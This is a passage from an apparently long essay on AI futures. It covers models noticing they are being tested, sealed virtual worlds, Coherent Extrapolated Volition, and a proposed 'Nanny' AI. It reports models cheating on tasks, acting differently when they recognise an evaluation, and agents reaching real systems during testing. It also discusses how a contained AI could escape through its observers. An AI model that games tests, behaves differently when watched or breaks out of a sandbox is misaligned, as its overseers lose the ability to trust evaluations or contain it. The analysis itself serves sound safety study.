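Noticing a test matters only if it changes what the AI does, and the results on this conflict. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. Peralice added one line to a task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%. The line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 53% of attempts instead of 57%.

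Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers found a gap in the other direction when they compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in roughly similar cases of real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Many had recognized the test but misunderstood its purpose. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

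Other work finds that noticing a test hardly affects how models behave. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of how models notice tests and react to them, and only one of the 15 correlations was statistically significant.

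If the inhabitants of a virtual world suspect they are being watched, then to judge their behaviour, the watchers would need to know what the inhabitants think the watchers want, which could be anything from kindness to war. The watchers can't just assume that the inhabitants are on their best behaviour and rate them slightly lower.

Making the world more realistic may not be enough either. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in real life. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test. The final choice in Cannell's scenario, in which one AI can save or doom everybody, would look suspicious to any AI that knew about testing.

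Models' awareness of being tested has already made assessments harder to trust. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its *Scheming research* page. This appears to be the case that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions, in which an outside evaluator declined because the model seemed to recognize the test. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's own report on the same model and thought that this awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

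Looking inside the AI might avoid the problem. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes another study, in which researchers trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it acted during a test as it would with real users. Cannell also wants judges to read the inhabitants' minds, but he thinks it may be impractical to do so for every important decision. Anyone studying a whole society would have to rely on samples.

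### What gets out when people watch

The virtual world has to be sealed in practice as well as in design, and in 2026 several developers disclosed that agents had reached real systems during testing. Even if the seal were perfect, the AI could still affect the outside world through the people watching it, as Chalmers pointed out.

Cannell would limit the information released from the sandbox according to the risk. People might learn only a dangerous AI's score. A score from 0 to 100 takes 7 bits. A chemical formula of 60 characters, each chosen from 64 symbols, takes 360 bits, and a novel of 500,000 characters takes 3 million bits. Culture is the hardest thing to copy safely because it has so much more room for something harmful.

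Cannell nevertheless sees little risk in letting the public watch a virtual world like television, as long as they don't take part. Chalmers thought that a superintelligence with some knowledge of humans could escape even if people only watched. They differ mostly in whether they assume the inhabitants know about humans. Inhabitants who have never heard of us have no reason to perform for us, but any who have read our books might do so convincingly.

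Watching the virtual world could go wrong even if no AI inside it were trying to escape. Viewers might adopt a cult from that world, or become so fond of one character that they campaign successfully for its release.

### A drug from the virtual world

Doctors in the virtual world might discover a drug for heart disease, test it in careful, honest trials, and see their patients recover. The drug may still be useless to us, because it works in virtual bodies that run on virtual chemistry. The doctors could never discover this problem, because the drug does work in their world.

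Suppose they test 100,000 substances, of which 100 would work in real people, and that the simulation is good enough for 95 of those 100 to pass the virtual trials. The value of the results then depends on how many of the other 99,900 pass as well (the numbers are invented):

| Useless substances that pass | Total that pass | Share that work in real people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5,090 | 1.9% |
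| 1% | 1,094 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 195 | 49% |

Even when the virtual chemistry is wrong about only 1% of useless substances, most of the drugs it recommends will fail. It is still a useful filter, because real laboratories can test 1,094 substances instead of 100,000. But copying only the drug with the most spectacular virtual results would be a mistake, because a simulation error is one of the most likely explanations for such results.

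Real trials would catch most failures but not every danger. If 3,000 volunteers take the drug and none has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate would cause 10,000 serious reactions among ten million patients. Drugs that humans invent carry the same risk, but an AI that knew about us and wanted to harm us could deliberately choose a slow poison, as a hostile oracle could.

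Ten million people would be taking a drug the AI had chosen, even though it had never left its computer. If the drug worked well, companies would stop making older ones, researchers would abandon their alternatives, and people would look to the virtual world for the next cure. They could still refuse the AI's drugs, but after a few decades they might have few other treatments left.

Drugs are also among the easier things to check. A city can try a road toll for a year and then abolish it, but nobody knows how to run a trial of a religion or a political idea, and both are hard to withdraw once people believe in them.

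### The people inside

Virtual doctors can find the drug only if virtual patients have heart disease. If those patients can suffer, the makers have created a great many sick people to study how to treat them.

Philosophers disagree about whether AIs in a sandboxed virtual world could suffer. Some think that only living tissue can be conscious. Chalmers thinks consciousness depends on how a system is organized. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job, so the person's behaviour never changes. It would be odd if a single chip switched off all experience, or if experience faded gradually while the person kept insisting that everything looked as bright as ever. So the person would probably still be conscious once the whole brain was electronic.

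The argument applies to a faithful copy of a human brain, but it doesn't settle whether a virtual person with a quite different design is conscious, even if that person complains convincingly of chest pain.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such minds "mind crime". He was thinking mainly of a superintelligence that simulates people in great detail to learn how they behave, then deletes them. If the simulations were detailed enough to be conscious, the machine could create, torment and kill vast numbers of people without anything happening outside the computer. Containment would not prevent this, because it protects only those outside. An AGI in a sealed world could also run simulations of its own, which its makers might not notice.

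Many lives could be lost even without a superintelligence. Cannell expects to run many worlds at once and remove those that are no longer informative. With 1,000 worlds of a million inhabitants each, removing half the worlds without saving anyone would end 500 million lives.

The simplest reply is that virtual people aren't conscious, but someone who gives even a 5% chance that they are should count the loss as 25 million expected deaths. The makers might instead fill the world with shallow characters who only look like people from a distance. Cannell thinks large populations are fairly easy to fake like this. Doing so could avoid most of the deaths, but not those of the inventors, who need real minds to invent anything.

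Another reply is that a virtual life may be well worth living, and that the inhabitants wouldn't exist without the experiment. This could justify creating happy inhabitants, but not giving them heart disease, just as giving a child a good life doesn't entitle parents to use the child for medical experiments.

Cannell accepts that the makers have duties to the inhabitants. He would avoid or fake pain where possible, and store the inhabitants instead of deleting them, so that people could revive them later. He estimates that storage costs about $100 a year per mind at 2022 prices, and that running a mind might eventually cost only $10 a year in electricity. At those rates, storing 100 billion minds would cost $10 trillion a year and running them $1 trillion. Chalmers, who called switching off a world of conscious AIs a form of genocide, suggested slowing it down instead. At a thousandth of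 normal speed, the inhabitants would live through about nine hours in one of our years.

Cannell also argues that, for now, the danger of losing the future to selfish AI outweighs what people owe to virtual minds. That might excuse a test that makes such a disaster less likely, but it is a much weaker excuse for Bussmann's scenario, where people keep the world running because they like its gadgets and music.

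Whatever the purpose, the inhabitants couldn't agree to take part, because the design is safe only if they don't know about it. Psychologists who deceive volunteers normally tell them the truth afterwards. The makers could do the same and offer each inhabitant a choice between staying, going into storage and leaving the virtual world. Some would presumably want to leave, and the makers would have to refuse them or let them out.

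## Coherent Extrapolated Volition AI

A sovereign acts without waiting for requests, unlike oracles, genies and sealed virtual worlds, which all leave people to decide what happens next. It might, for example, run a country's hospitals for decades, moving staff and money as it sees fit. Since nobody has to approve its plans, the outcome depends almost entirely on its goals.

Coherent Extrapolated Volition AI is a sovereign that tries to do what humanity would want if people were wiser. *60+ Possible Futures* calls it "immensely omnibenevolent" but doesn't explain how the AI finds out what people want. The method comes from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI works out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and "had grown up farther together". It then acts on those wishes where they agree.

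Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what someone wants, which may differ from what they ask for. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Extrapolating his volition means working out what he would ask for if he were better informed.

### How it would work

The proposal comes down to five steps:

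1. The AI models the mind of every living person, in as much detail as it needs.
2. It estimates how their wishes would change if they learned more, thought longer, improved themselves and talked to other people who were doing the same.
3. It compares the results and looks for strong agreement.
4. It acts where the agreement is strong, and leaves other matters to people.
5. It asks what process people would want in its place. If there is a clear answer, it rewrites itself.

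The second step can remove wishes as well as add them. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and claims that Steve is a danger to others. His real reason is hatred, and he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI doesn't count the murder as part of his volition.

Because of the fifth step, the programmers don't have to get everything right. Their version, which Yudkowsky calls the initial dynamic, only has to be good enough to find out what humanity would want in its place. Humanity might prefer a better way of extrapolating wishes, a constitution or no AI at all.

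Yudkowsky uses three terms for the ways an extrapolation can be unreliable:

| Term | What it measures | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread | How unpredictable the wish is | There is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow |
| Muddle | How far the wish contradicts itself | You will want a banana if you don't have one, and won't want it if you do |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to you today | Short if you would agree at once, long if you couldn't understand it at all |

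All three should make the AI more cautious, especially about changing things. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it might well stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

The AI also weighs how strong and how settled each wish is, rather than simply following the majority. Suppose 60% of people would mildly like to ban street musicians and 10% would hate the ban. If a mild wish counts as 1, a strong one counts as 4, and the majority's wish gets half weight because it is unsettled, the ban gets 60 × 1 × 0.5 = 30 points and its opponents get 10 × 4 = 40, so the AI doesn't ban the musicians.

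### Three people on an island

Suppose that Ada, Ben and Cleo are the only people in the world, and that the AI has to deal with three matters on their island:

| Matter | What they want now | What they would want after extrapolation | What the AI does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The old well, which has arsenic in it | Ada wants a pump, Ben wants no change, and Cleo wants to keep the well because her grandmother dug it | All three want the arsenic gone | Filters the water |
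| An empty field | Ada wants a football pitch, Ben an orchard and Cleo a paddock | The same three things, even more strongly | Leaves the field to them |
| A drug that abolishes grief | None of them has thought about it | It depends on what they learn first | Neither hands out the drug nor destroys it |

Nobody asked for a filter because nobody knew about the arsenic. The AI can still be confident that they would all want one if they knew. The distance between their current wishes and their extrapolated ones is short, since a single laboratory report would persuade them.

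The drug is a harder case because the islanders' decision can depend on whether they first learn how badly grief can damage people or what they would lose if the dead no longer mattered to them. In a simple example, each islander starts at 50 on a scale from 0 (firmly against the drug) to 100 (firmly for it). The first lesson moves them 20 points and the second only 10, because they have begun to make up their minds. Islanders who learn about the damage first end at 50 + 20 − 10 = 60 and want the drug, while those who learn about the loss first end at 50 − 20 + 10 = 40 and reject it.

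In both cases all three agree. An AI that tried only one order would find perfect agreement and act on it, so it has to try both. It then finds a large spread and keeps the options open. The AI still isn't neutral, because if Ada asks about the drug, it has to mention one of the two facts first, and its choice could decide the matter.

### The argument for the proposal

The argument that a sovereign should have this goal rests on three premises:

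1. People can't write a complete and correct list of their values.
2. Some of the values they would list are mistaken.
3. What people would agree on after learning more and thinking longer is a better guide than any one party's list.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, supports the first premise with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that are good in themselves. The list starts with life, consciousness, activity, health and strength, and is still incomplete after more than 25 further items. Omitting a value from a sovereign AI can be disastrous. For example, an AI with a rule to keep people safe but no rule about freedom might lock everyone indoors.

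The history of morality supports the second premise. If the ancient Greeks had programmed their values into a superintelligence, the future might have been full of deaths in battle, which they considered glorious. Most people now think earlier societies were badly wrong about slavery, and ours is very unlikely to be the first society to have made no serious moral mistakes.

For the third, Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are afraid of making a mistake and ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American building a superintelligence. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be no use. They could more usefully advise him to distrust his present opinions, work out what he would think if he were wiser, and include the whole world in case he is still wrong, but then they should take the same advice themselves.

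Part of the case for coherent extrapolated volition is that it could reduce conflict over AI. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree to measure it, and rival groups might likewise accept a procedure for choosing an AI's values before they know its result. If a company instead announced that its AI would impose the company's own values, everyone else would have a reason to stop the company.

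The third premise is still the weakest. A procedure can be better than anyone's list without being good enough to control the future, especially if a small fault in it could have enormous effects.

### Whether the wishes would agree

People's wishes might not converge, however much they learned. Yudkowsky was fairly hopeful that they would, because many disagreements come from factual mistakes and hostile wishes tend to cancel out. For example, Catholics and Protestants in Belfast who hate each other have opposing wishes, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well, so their wishes add up. Where people don't agree, the AI does nothing, and if they agree on nothing, it should shut down safely.

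According to Arbital, a total lack of agreement would more likely mean that the programmers had chosen a silly definition of what people want. Nearly everyone would presumably object to an AI that turned them into paperclips. It is possible to help even people whose preferences are inconsistent. Someone might prefer onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helpful cook could let them choose among all three toppings at once and make sure none is poisonous.

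This is a good answer to the worry that the AI would force a false agreement on people, but it makes the scenario less impressive. If people agree only about dangers, the AI might prevent wars and epidemics and leave almost everything else as it is. Yudkowsky compared the result to emergency first aid, which is far less than Bussmann's "best possible future".

### How much depends on the method

The grief drug example shows that one detail of the extrapolation can reverse the outcome. Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final systems, each the best by its own standard. He didn't mind much, as long as the result was a good place to live. He would let the programmers try a second or third definition if the first failed, but not a sixteenth, because by then they would in effect be choosing the future themselves.

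Thomas Cederborg found a more alarming case, which Yudkowsky added to the Arbital page in 2023. It concerns a way of combining wishes in which representatives of different views bargain with one another, as in a parliament. If they can't agree, the system picks one person at random to decide everything. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell. For the other 99%, a good future is worth 1, an empty one 0 and hell −100. Without a deal, they can expect

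0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

That is slightly worse than an empty future. The 99% would therefore rather give the 1% all the world's resources than take the gamble, provided the 1% promised not to create hell.

The obvious fix is to have the AI do nothing if the bargaining fails, which removes this particular threat. But the original rule looks fair because it gives everyone the same chance, and many people might have approved it. Yudkowsky agreed with Cederborg and wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to build the system.

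### Whose wishes count

Yudkowsky would start with everyone alive at the time, including infants and people who have never heard of AI. The AI wouldn't extrapolate the wishes of animals, the dead or people not yet born, but it would protect any of them if the living would, on reflection, want it to. A small group that cared deeply about animals might be enough to get them protected, because few people would strongly want to hurt them.

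Arbital gives several reasons for starting with all living people. We don't know what an extrapolated wasp would want, and we might regret giving it a vote. A mistake in the original list might be hard to undo, whereas living people could always vote to extend the list. Living people are also the ones who can object to the project, so including all of them is the easiest rule to agree on.

One commenter replied that this rule is much less obvious than it looks. Other people might want to count every creature with wishes, everyone who has ever lived, or future generations, or to weight people by their present influence. By common estimates, more than 100 billion people have died, so if they all had votes, the living would hold less than a tenth of the total. The commenter also pointed out that equal votes would reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved,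 so the rule might not avoid a fight.

Digital minds are the hardest case because they are easy to copy. If they had votes from the start, someone could sway the result by making a billion copies of a supporter the day before the count, but without votes they would depend on human goodwill. Yudkowsky worried that a majority might, even after extrapolation, want the right to create such minds and torture them. The victims would have no say in a decision that carried no risk for the voters.

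He later suggested a check for this case. The AI would extrapolate the wishes of the people who contributed to the project, who could then accept or reject the result for everyone. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's wishes that showed no concern for others. The check might save the digital minds, but it gives the builders a special vote, which the original proposal was meant to avoid.

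### Wishes we wouldn't recognize

An extrapolated person may be very different from the original. A commenter on the Arbital page describes a problem raised by the philosopher David Sobel, in which a perfectly informed self finds the original's life so limited and hopeless by comparison that it recommends death. The commenter proposes giving the extrapolated self only knowledge and skills that the original could acquire with enough time and resources. It would then see the original as misinformed rather than hopeless, and would know how to improve things.

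Yudkowsky's own safeguard was to give little weight to wishes that we could never understand, unless they are warnings. But somebody still has to decide how far the AI may go beyond people's present views. He points out that even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from marriage between black and white people. An AI that went only as far as they would readily accept would have kept that prejudice, while one that went much further would have required them to trust a future that disgusted them.

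### Nobody can check the answer

If the AI's conclusions are sure to shock us, we will find it hard to tell a wise conclusion from one caused by a bug. Yudkowsky considered a Last Judge, an especially tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and say only yes or no. Because the judge can't give any other answer, they can't rewrite the future to suit themselves. On the Arbital page, he adds that the judge could sit in a room full of explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that nobody else learns what the AI had planned.

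A judge could easily make the wrong decision. Ancient Greeks would have rejected a future without glorious deaths, and a judge today might reject something just as harmless. The predicted future might also contain something that manipulates whoever looks at it, as an oracle's answer could.

Repeated attempts make the check weaker. Suppose the programmers keep producing faulty designs, and the judge has a 10% chance of missing the faults in each one. The chance that a faulty design gets through is 10% after one attempt, 27% after three (1 − 0.9³) and 72% after twelve (1 − 0.9¹²).

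### Davis and the admirable dead

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought it unnecessary and dangerous to have an AI look for a better morality than ours. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) suggested choosing a group of admirable people whose biographies the AI has read, and who are dead so that the AI can't change their minds. The AI should then do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

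Davis meant this only as a minimum standard to stop an AI from exterminating or enslaving people. He would feel safer with an AI that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that "decides to consider the question for itself". A superintelligence might conclude that humans are vermin and that a worthier species should replace us. He thought we would be entitled to resist even if that conclusion followed from the true theory of morality.

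His rule is easy to explain and covers the worst cases, but it may be closer to Yudkowsky's proposal than it appears. Few admirable people from the past had an opinion on uploading minds into computers, so the AI would have to work out what they would have thought if somebody had explained it to them. This is also extrapolation, though it goes less far and covers a much smaller group. The choice of group would matter a great deal, since many admired people of 1700 had no serious objection to slavery.

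Davis also thought that teaching an AI about ethics would be one of the easier problems, because an AI that wanted to manipulate people would need to understand their morals anyway. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from MIRI, which published Yudkowsky's proposal, objected that Davis had overstated Bostrom's claims. For example, Bostrom never described building a generally intelligent machine as easy.

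Davis was probably right that an AI would come to understand morality fairly easily, since present-day language models can explain at length why it is wrong to break into other people's computers. He also saw no great technical difficulty in getting an AI to follow a morality it understood, but this has turned out to be harder. OpenAI's agents still broke into Hugging Face.

### Moral rightness and moral permissibility

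Yudkowsky's proposal is an example of indirect normativity. Pablo defines this in *Indirect normativity* as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses two alternatives that refer to morality itself.

The first is moral rightness, in which the makers tell the AI to do whatever is morally right and let it work out what that is. Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, had already argued that a superintelligence could easily surpass us at moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. The mathematician Olle Häggström discussed moral rightness on his blog, concentrating on it as the main alternative to extrapolated volition (Häggström 2014). An advantage of this approach is that nobody needs to decide whose wishes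 count or how far to extrapolate them.

Telling an AI to do what is morally right could go wrong in two ways. There may be no moral truth for the AI to find, in which case the instruction means nothing. Or the moral truth may be terrible for us. If the right thing to do is to create as much pleasure as possible, the AI might replace humanity with matter arranged only to feel pleasure.

Bostrom's other alternative, moral permissibility, avoids that sacrifice. The AI follows humanity's extrapolated volition but rules out anything morally forbidden. It may be best to give all your savings to charity, but most people think you may keep some. Similarly, an AI might be permitted to leave humanity in existence even if a universe of pure pleasure would be better. The proposal still depends on there being a truth about what is forbidden, and Bostrom would have the AI shut down if there is none.

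A reader in *Superintelligence 24*, a later discussion in Grace's reading group, thought nobody should ever tell an AI not to worry about what is right. Yudkowsky's partial answer was that if a moral argument is so clear that every open-minded person would accept it, extrapolated people will accept it too, and the AI will act on it. An AI that follows extrapolated volition would therefore differ from one that aims at moral rightness only if there are moral truths that we would reject even after long and careful thought. People who believe in such truths have a reason to prefer the AI that aims at moral rightness, while everyone else has a reason to fear it.

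### Morality that AI finds by itself

In Bussmann's Convergent Morality AI scenario, an AGI learns the morality that humanity would eventually have reached as it improves itself, and changes its own goal to match. Nobody has to choose a moral goal for it. If this worked, the result would be much like that of Coherent Extrapolated Volition AI, without the need to build in the extrapolation.

Bussmann notes that this scenario requires the orthogonality thesis to be false. According to that thesis, which Bostrom named, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An AI that wants only paperclips could understand ethics without adopting it, just as a historian can understand the Aztec religion without believing in it. The AI would also have a reason to keep its goal, since it would make fewer paperclips if it cared about morality.

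Convergent Morality AI needs three things to be true:

1. There is a morality on which humans and AIs would both converge.
2. A sufficiently intelligent AI would discover it.
3. The discovery would make the AI care about it.

Moral rightness needs something like the first two, but not the third, because the makers give the AI the goal of acting morally. The orthogonality thesis contradicts the third as a general rule. It still allows for an AI that changes its goal when it learns about ethics, but somebody would have to design the AI that way or get lucky.

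People who reject the thesis may think that understanding why suffering is bad already involves wanting to prevent it. Clever, well-informed criminals are some evidence against this, though a defender could say they haven't fully understood why suffering is bad. Yudkowsky once held a similar view. At sixteen he thought it would be enough to create a powerful self-improving machine and let it go, and he didn't acknowledge the mistake until he was twenty.

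The first premise is also in doubt. In *Dialogue*, an online debate, one participant argues that neither humans nor language models have found a natural abstraction of goodness, a concept that very different minds would arrive at because it fits the world. On this view, our moral ideas work fairly well in situations close to everyday life but fail badly outside them, where a superintelligence would mostly have to act.

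The approaches therefore rely on different assumptions:

| Approach | What has to be true | What might happen if it isn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | People would agree about enough, and the AI can work out what | The AI does nothing, or serves wishes that people would never have had |
| Moral rightness | There is a moral truth that the AI can find, and it is good for us | The AI has no clear goal, or sacrifices humanity |
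| Moral permissibility | There is a truth about what is forbidden, and people would agree about enough | The AI shuts down, or forbids too much or too little |
| Davis's minimum standard | The AI can judge what dead people would think of new situations | The AI keeps old prejudices, or misses a new kind of harm |
| Convergent Morality AI | Intelligence leads to morality | The AI keeps whatever goal it started with |

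### Later versions and Yudkowsky's own view

Later writers tried to make the idea more precise. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), which Pablo lists as further reading, Paul Christiano imagined a person in a simulated environment with unlimited computing power and as much time as they need. The AI pursues whatever goal that person would eventually write down. This replaces vague phrases such as "knew more" with a definite procedure, but the outcome depends even more on the person and on what long isolation would do to them.

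Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that a new insight had made his essay on coherent extrapolated volition obsolete in only two days. He kept the main idea, though he said he might scrap it within a year. *Coherent extrapolated volition*, an encyclopedia article, is therefore only partly right to report that he called the concept outdated almost immediately. He had confused a process for asking humanity what it wants with a set of rules for a pleasant world to live in. He decided that his detailed requirements for how much agreement the AI needs belonged mainly to the second. If they applied to the first, people might need near-unanimity to replace the programmers' first attempt.

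He changed his mind more about when to use it. On the Arbital page, he describes it as the ideal goal for an autonomous superintelligence if its makers are extremely confident that they can give the AI a very complicated goal. He doesn't recommend it for a first attempt. Terms such as "know more" are hard to define, so the programmers would probably first need to build an AI that learns what people mean, then explain extrapolated volition to it.

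Yudkowsky preferred to start with a more limited AI, closer to a genie, that would carry out some task to remove the immediate danger from other AI projects. Coherent extrapolated volition could be what everyone agreed in advance to do next. By 2023 he was more pessimistic, and wrote that it probably wasn't a good idea for humans as they are now to attempt it, even if they had a long time to think.

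### Risks

By definition, no scenario has a better outcome than Coherent Extrapolated Volition AI at its best, but few designs rely so heavily on getting everything right the first time. Suppose the makers have to keep the AI's goal stable while it rewrites itself, model people accurately, extrapolate their wishes sensibly and combine those wishes fairly. If each task has an independent 90% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A one-in-three chance of a serious fault would be dangerous even in an oracle, whose answers people could ignore.

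Yudkowsky argued that the design has a built-in safeguard. If people would come to regret what the AI was doing, it should foresee this and change course or shut down. This would correct many bad decisions, but not a fault in the extrapolation itself, because the AI uses the same extrapolation to predict regret. If it had badly misunderstood humanity, it could confidently but wrongly predict that people would be grateful.

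Until the launch, Yudkowsky would let the programmers switch the AI off but not steer it, since steering it would amount to taking over the world. He thought they would eventually have to set it irrevocably in motion. It would then probably be a singleton, and nobody outside it could repair it. If its makers had allowed for too little moral change, the result would be value lock-in.

Serious harm could come earlier, because models of eight billion minds might be detailed enough to suffer. A dishonest group could also claim to be extrapolating everyone's wishes while secretly giving its own members a thousand votes each. Outsiders could hardly detect this from the results, since they would have been told to expect surprises.

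Yudkowsky thought that after its launch the AI shouldn't argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because they might stop thinking for themselves and simply ask it what to believe. He also said that it would have no moral authority and that nobody would be obliged to agree with it. So if it closed every school, as he once suggested a wiser humanity might want, parents would be free to object, but they would have no way to find out whether they were wrong about schools or the AI had misjudged them.

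## AI that governs under a narrower mandate

A Coherent Extrapolated Volition AI has to work out what eight billion people would want if they were wiser. A sovereign AI could have a much simpler job, such as stopping anyone from building a second superintelligence or carrying out whatever people vote for. Its makers would only have to specify what the AI may do, not define the best possible future, and people would decide the rest.

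Tegmark's gatekeeper, the Nanny proposed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and several entries in *60+ Possible Futures* all give an AI lasting power on terms like these:

| Scenario | When the AI acts | What sets it apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gatekeeper | When someone might build a rival superintelligence | It does little else |
| Nanny AI | When a technology becomes too dangerous | It also fights disease and scarcity, and its rule is temporary |
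| Protector | In an emergency, or in secret | It guards against every kind of disaster |
| Democratic AI | When a majority has voted for its proposal | People decide each time |
| Pareto Optimal AI | When nobody would rather it did nothing | One person can block it |
| Value Lock-in AI | Whenever it can serve the values of 2027 | Nobody can revise those values |
| Transparent Corrigible AI | Whenever its current goal requires it | People can revise the goal |

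### Gatekeepers and protectors

Tegmark's gatekeeper interferes only as much as necessary to prevent another superintelligence. In Conn's summary of the scenario, robots slightly less intelligent than humans are common and some people have merged with machines, but technological progress has stopped forever. Bussmann's Lingering Pivotal Act AI is stricter because it blocks any second AGI. His Disappearing Pivotal Act AI makes AGI impossible to build and then destroys itself. This would be the least intrusive version, but it is hard to see how the AI could stop people from trying again 300 years after it destroyed itself.

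Even this short mandate requires enormous powers. The gatekeeper has to watch data centres, chip factories and laboratories worldwide and decide what counts as a rival. Suppose brain implants make their wearers 5% more capable every year. After 50 years the wearers are more than 11 times as capable as when they started, though no single upgrade made them superintelligent. The gatekeeper has to choose which upgrade to forbid, and that choice limits how far humans may develop.

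Bussmann's Protector AI intervenes only when humanity as a whole is at risk. It would deflect an asteroid that could kill everyone, but it wouldn't end a war that killed fifty million people. Tegmark's Protector God intervenes much more often. It maximizes human happiness, but only in ways that let people feel in control of their own destiny, so it might prevent the war by making a general miss a train.

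An emergency is also hard to define. Suppose the protector acts only against threats with at least a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. If a hundred threats arise over the centuries, each with a 0.9% chance, it ignores them all, and humanity has about a 60% chance of dying out (1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰). To do its job, the protector would have to keep a running total of the risk and step in much more often than Bussmann's description suggests.

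Secrecy has a cost too. People can't complain to a ruler they don't believe in, let alone repair it.

### Goertzel's Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, imagined an AGI about as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. Its makers would program it to:

- keep its original goals, and not change its own intelligence quickly
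- help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful goods
- prevent technologies that would stop it from doing its job
- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance
- listen to thoughtful people who think it has misunderstood its goals
- hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years

The delay would give people time to learn how to bring about a good Singularity, in which AI far beyond human level transforms the world. Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves, though the AI Nanny would hand humanity over to a more powerful AI. Goertzel suggests that if nobody has found a safe successor after 200 years (a number he calls somewhat arbitrary), people could relaunch the Nanny for another couple of centuries. His journal article *Should Humanity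 Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considers a Nanny that prevents the Singularity forever, which would be much like a gatekeeper with extra duties.

He bases his argument on five premises:

1. People can't in practice stop the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
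3. Humans become less and less able to monitor technology and prevent disasters.
4. A Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would very probably bring about a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

He concludes that trying to build a Nanny is probably a good idea. He supports the first premise by arguing that if the United States gave up AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would see an opportunity rather than an example to follow. For the second, he asks what a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists could do if they joined forces with terrorists. The fifth premise is a value judgement that counts against the permanent version in his later article.

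The conclusion also depends on there being no better option. Goertzel admitted that the Nanny was odious and challenged critics to name a realistic alternative that was less odious. Five months later, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) denied that people have to choose between holding AGI back and rushing into the unknown. They doubted that any method could guarantee a friendly AGI, but thought developers could still improve the odds.

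People have good reason to want more time, however. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI that speeds up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, so that people would have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, for example about new weapons. If a century normally brings 50 such decisions, people have an average of two years for each, but they would have only about five weeks for each if all 50 arrived within five years.

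### Needing the alignment first

The main objection is to the fourth premise. An AI that can police the whole world can also ruin it, so its makers need to solve most of the alignment problem before they switch it on. But the delay was supposed to give them time to do that. For example, to avoid actions that a strong majority would oppose, the Nanny has to predict what billions of people would think of plans they have never heard of, which is a small part of what Coherent Extrapolated Volition AI has to do. The Nanny must also accept correction and be willing to give up power.

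Goertzel replies that the Nanny avoids a very hard problem, that of keeping an AI's goals stable while it makes itself vastly more intelligent. This is a real advantage, but its value depends on how many other problems remain. Suppose a good superintelligence requires solutions to five independent problems, and a Nanny requires solutions to four of them. People have a 70% chance of solving each one if they build now, and a 95% chance if they can work on it for 200 years first:

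| Plan | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| Build a superintelligence now | 0.7⁵ = 17% |
| Build a Nanny now and solve the fifth problem under its protection | 0.7⁴ × 0.95 = 23% |
| Gain the 200 years in some other way, then build a superintelligence | 0.95⁵ = 77% |

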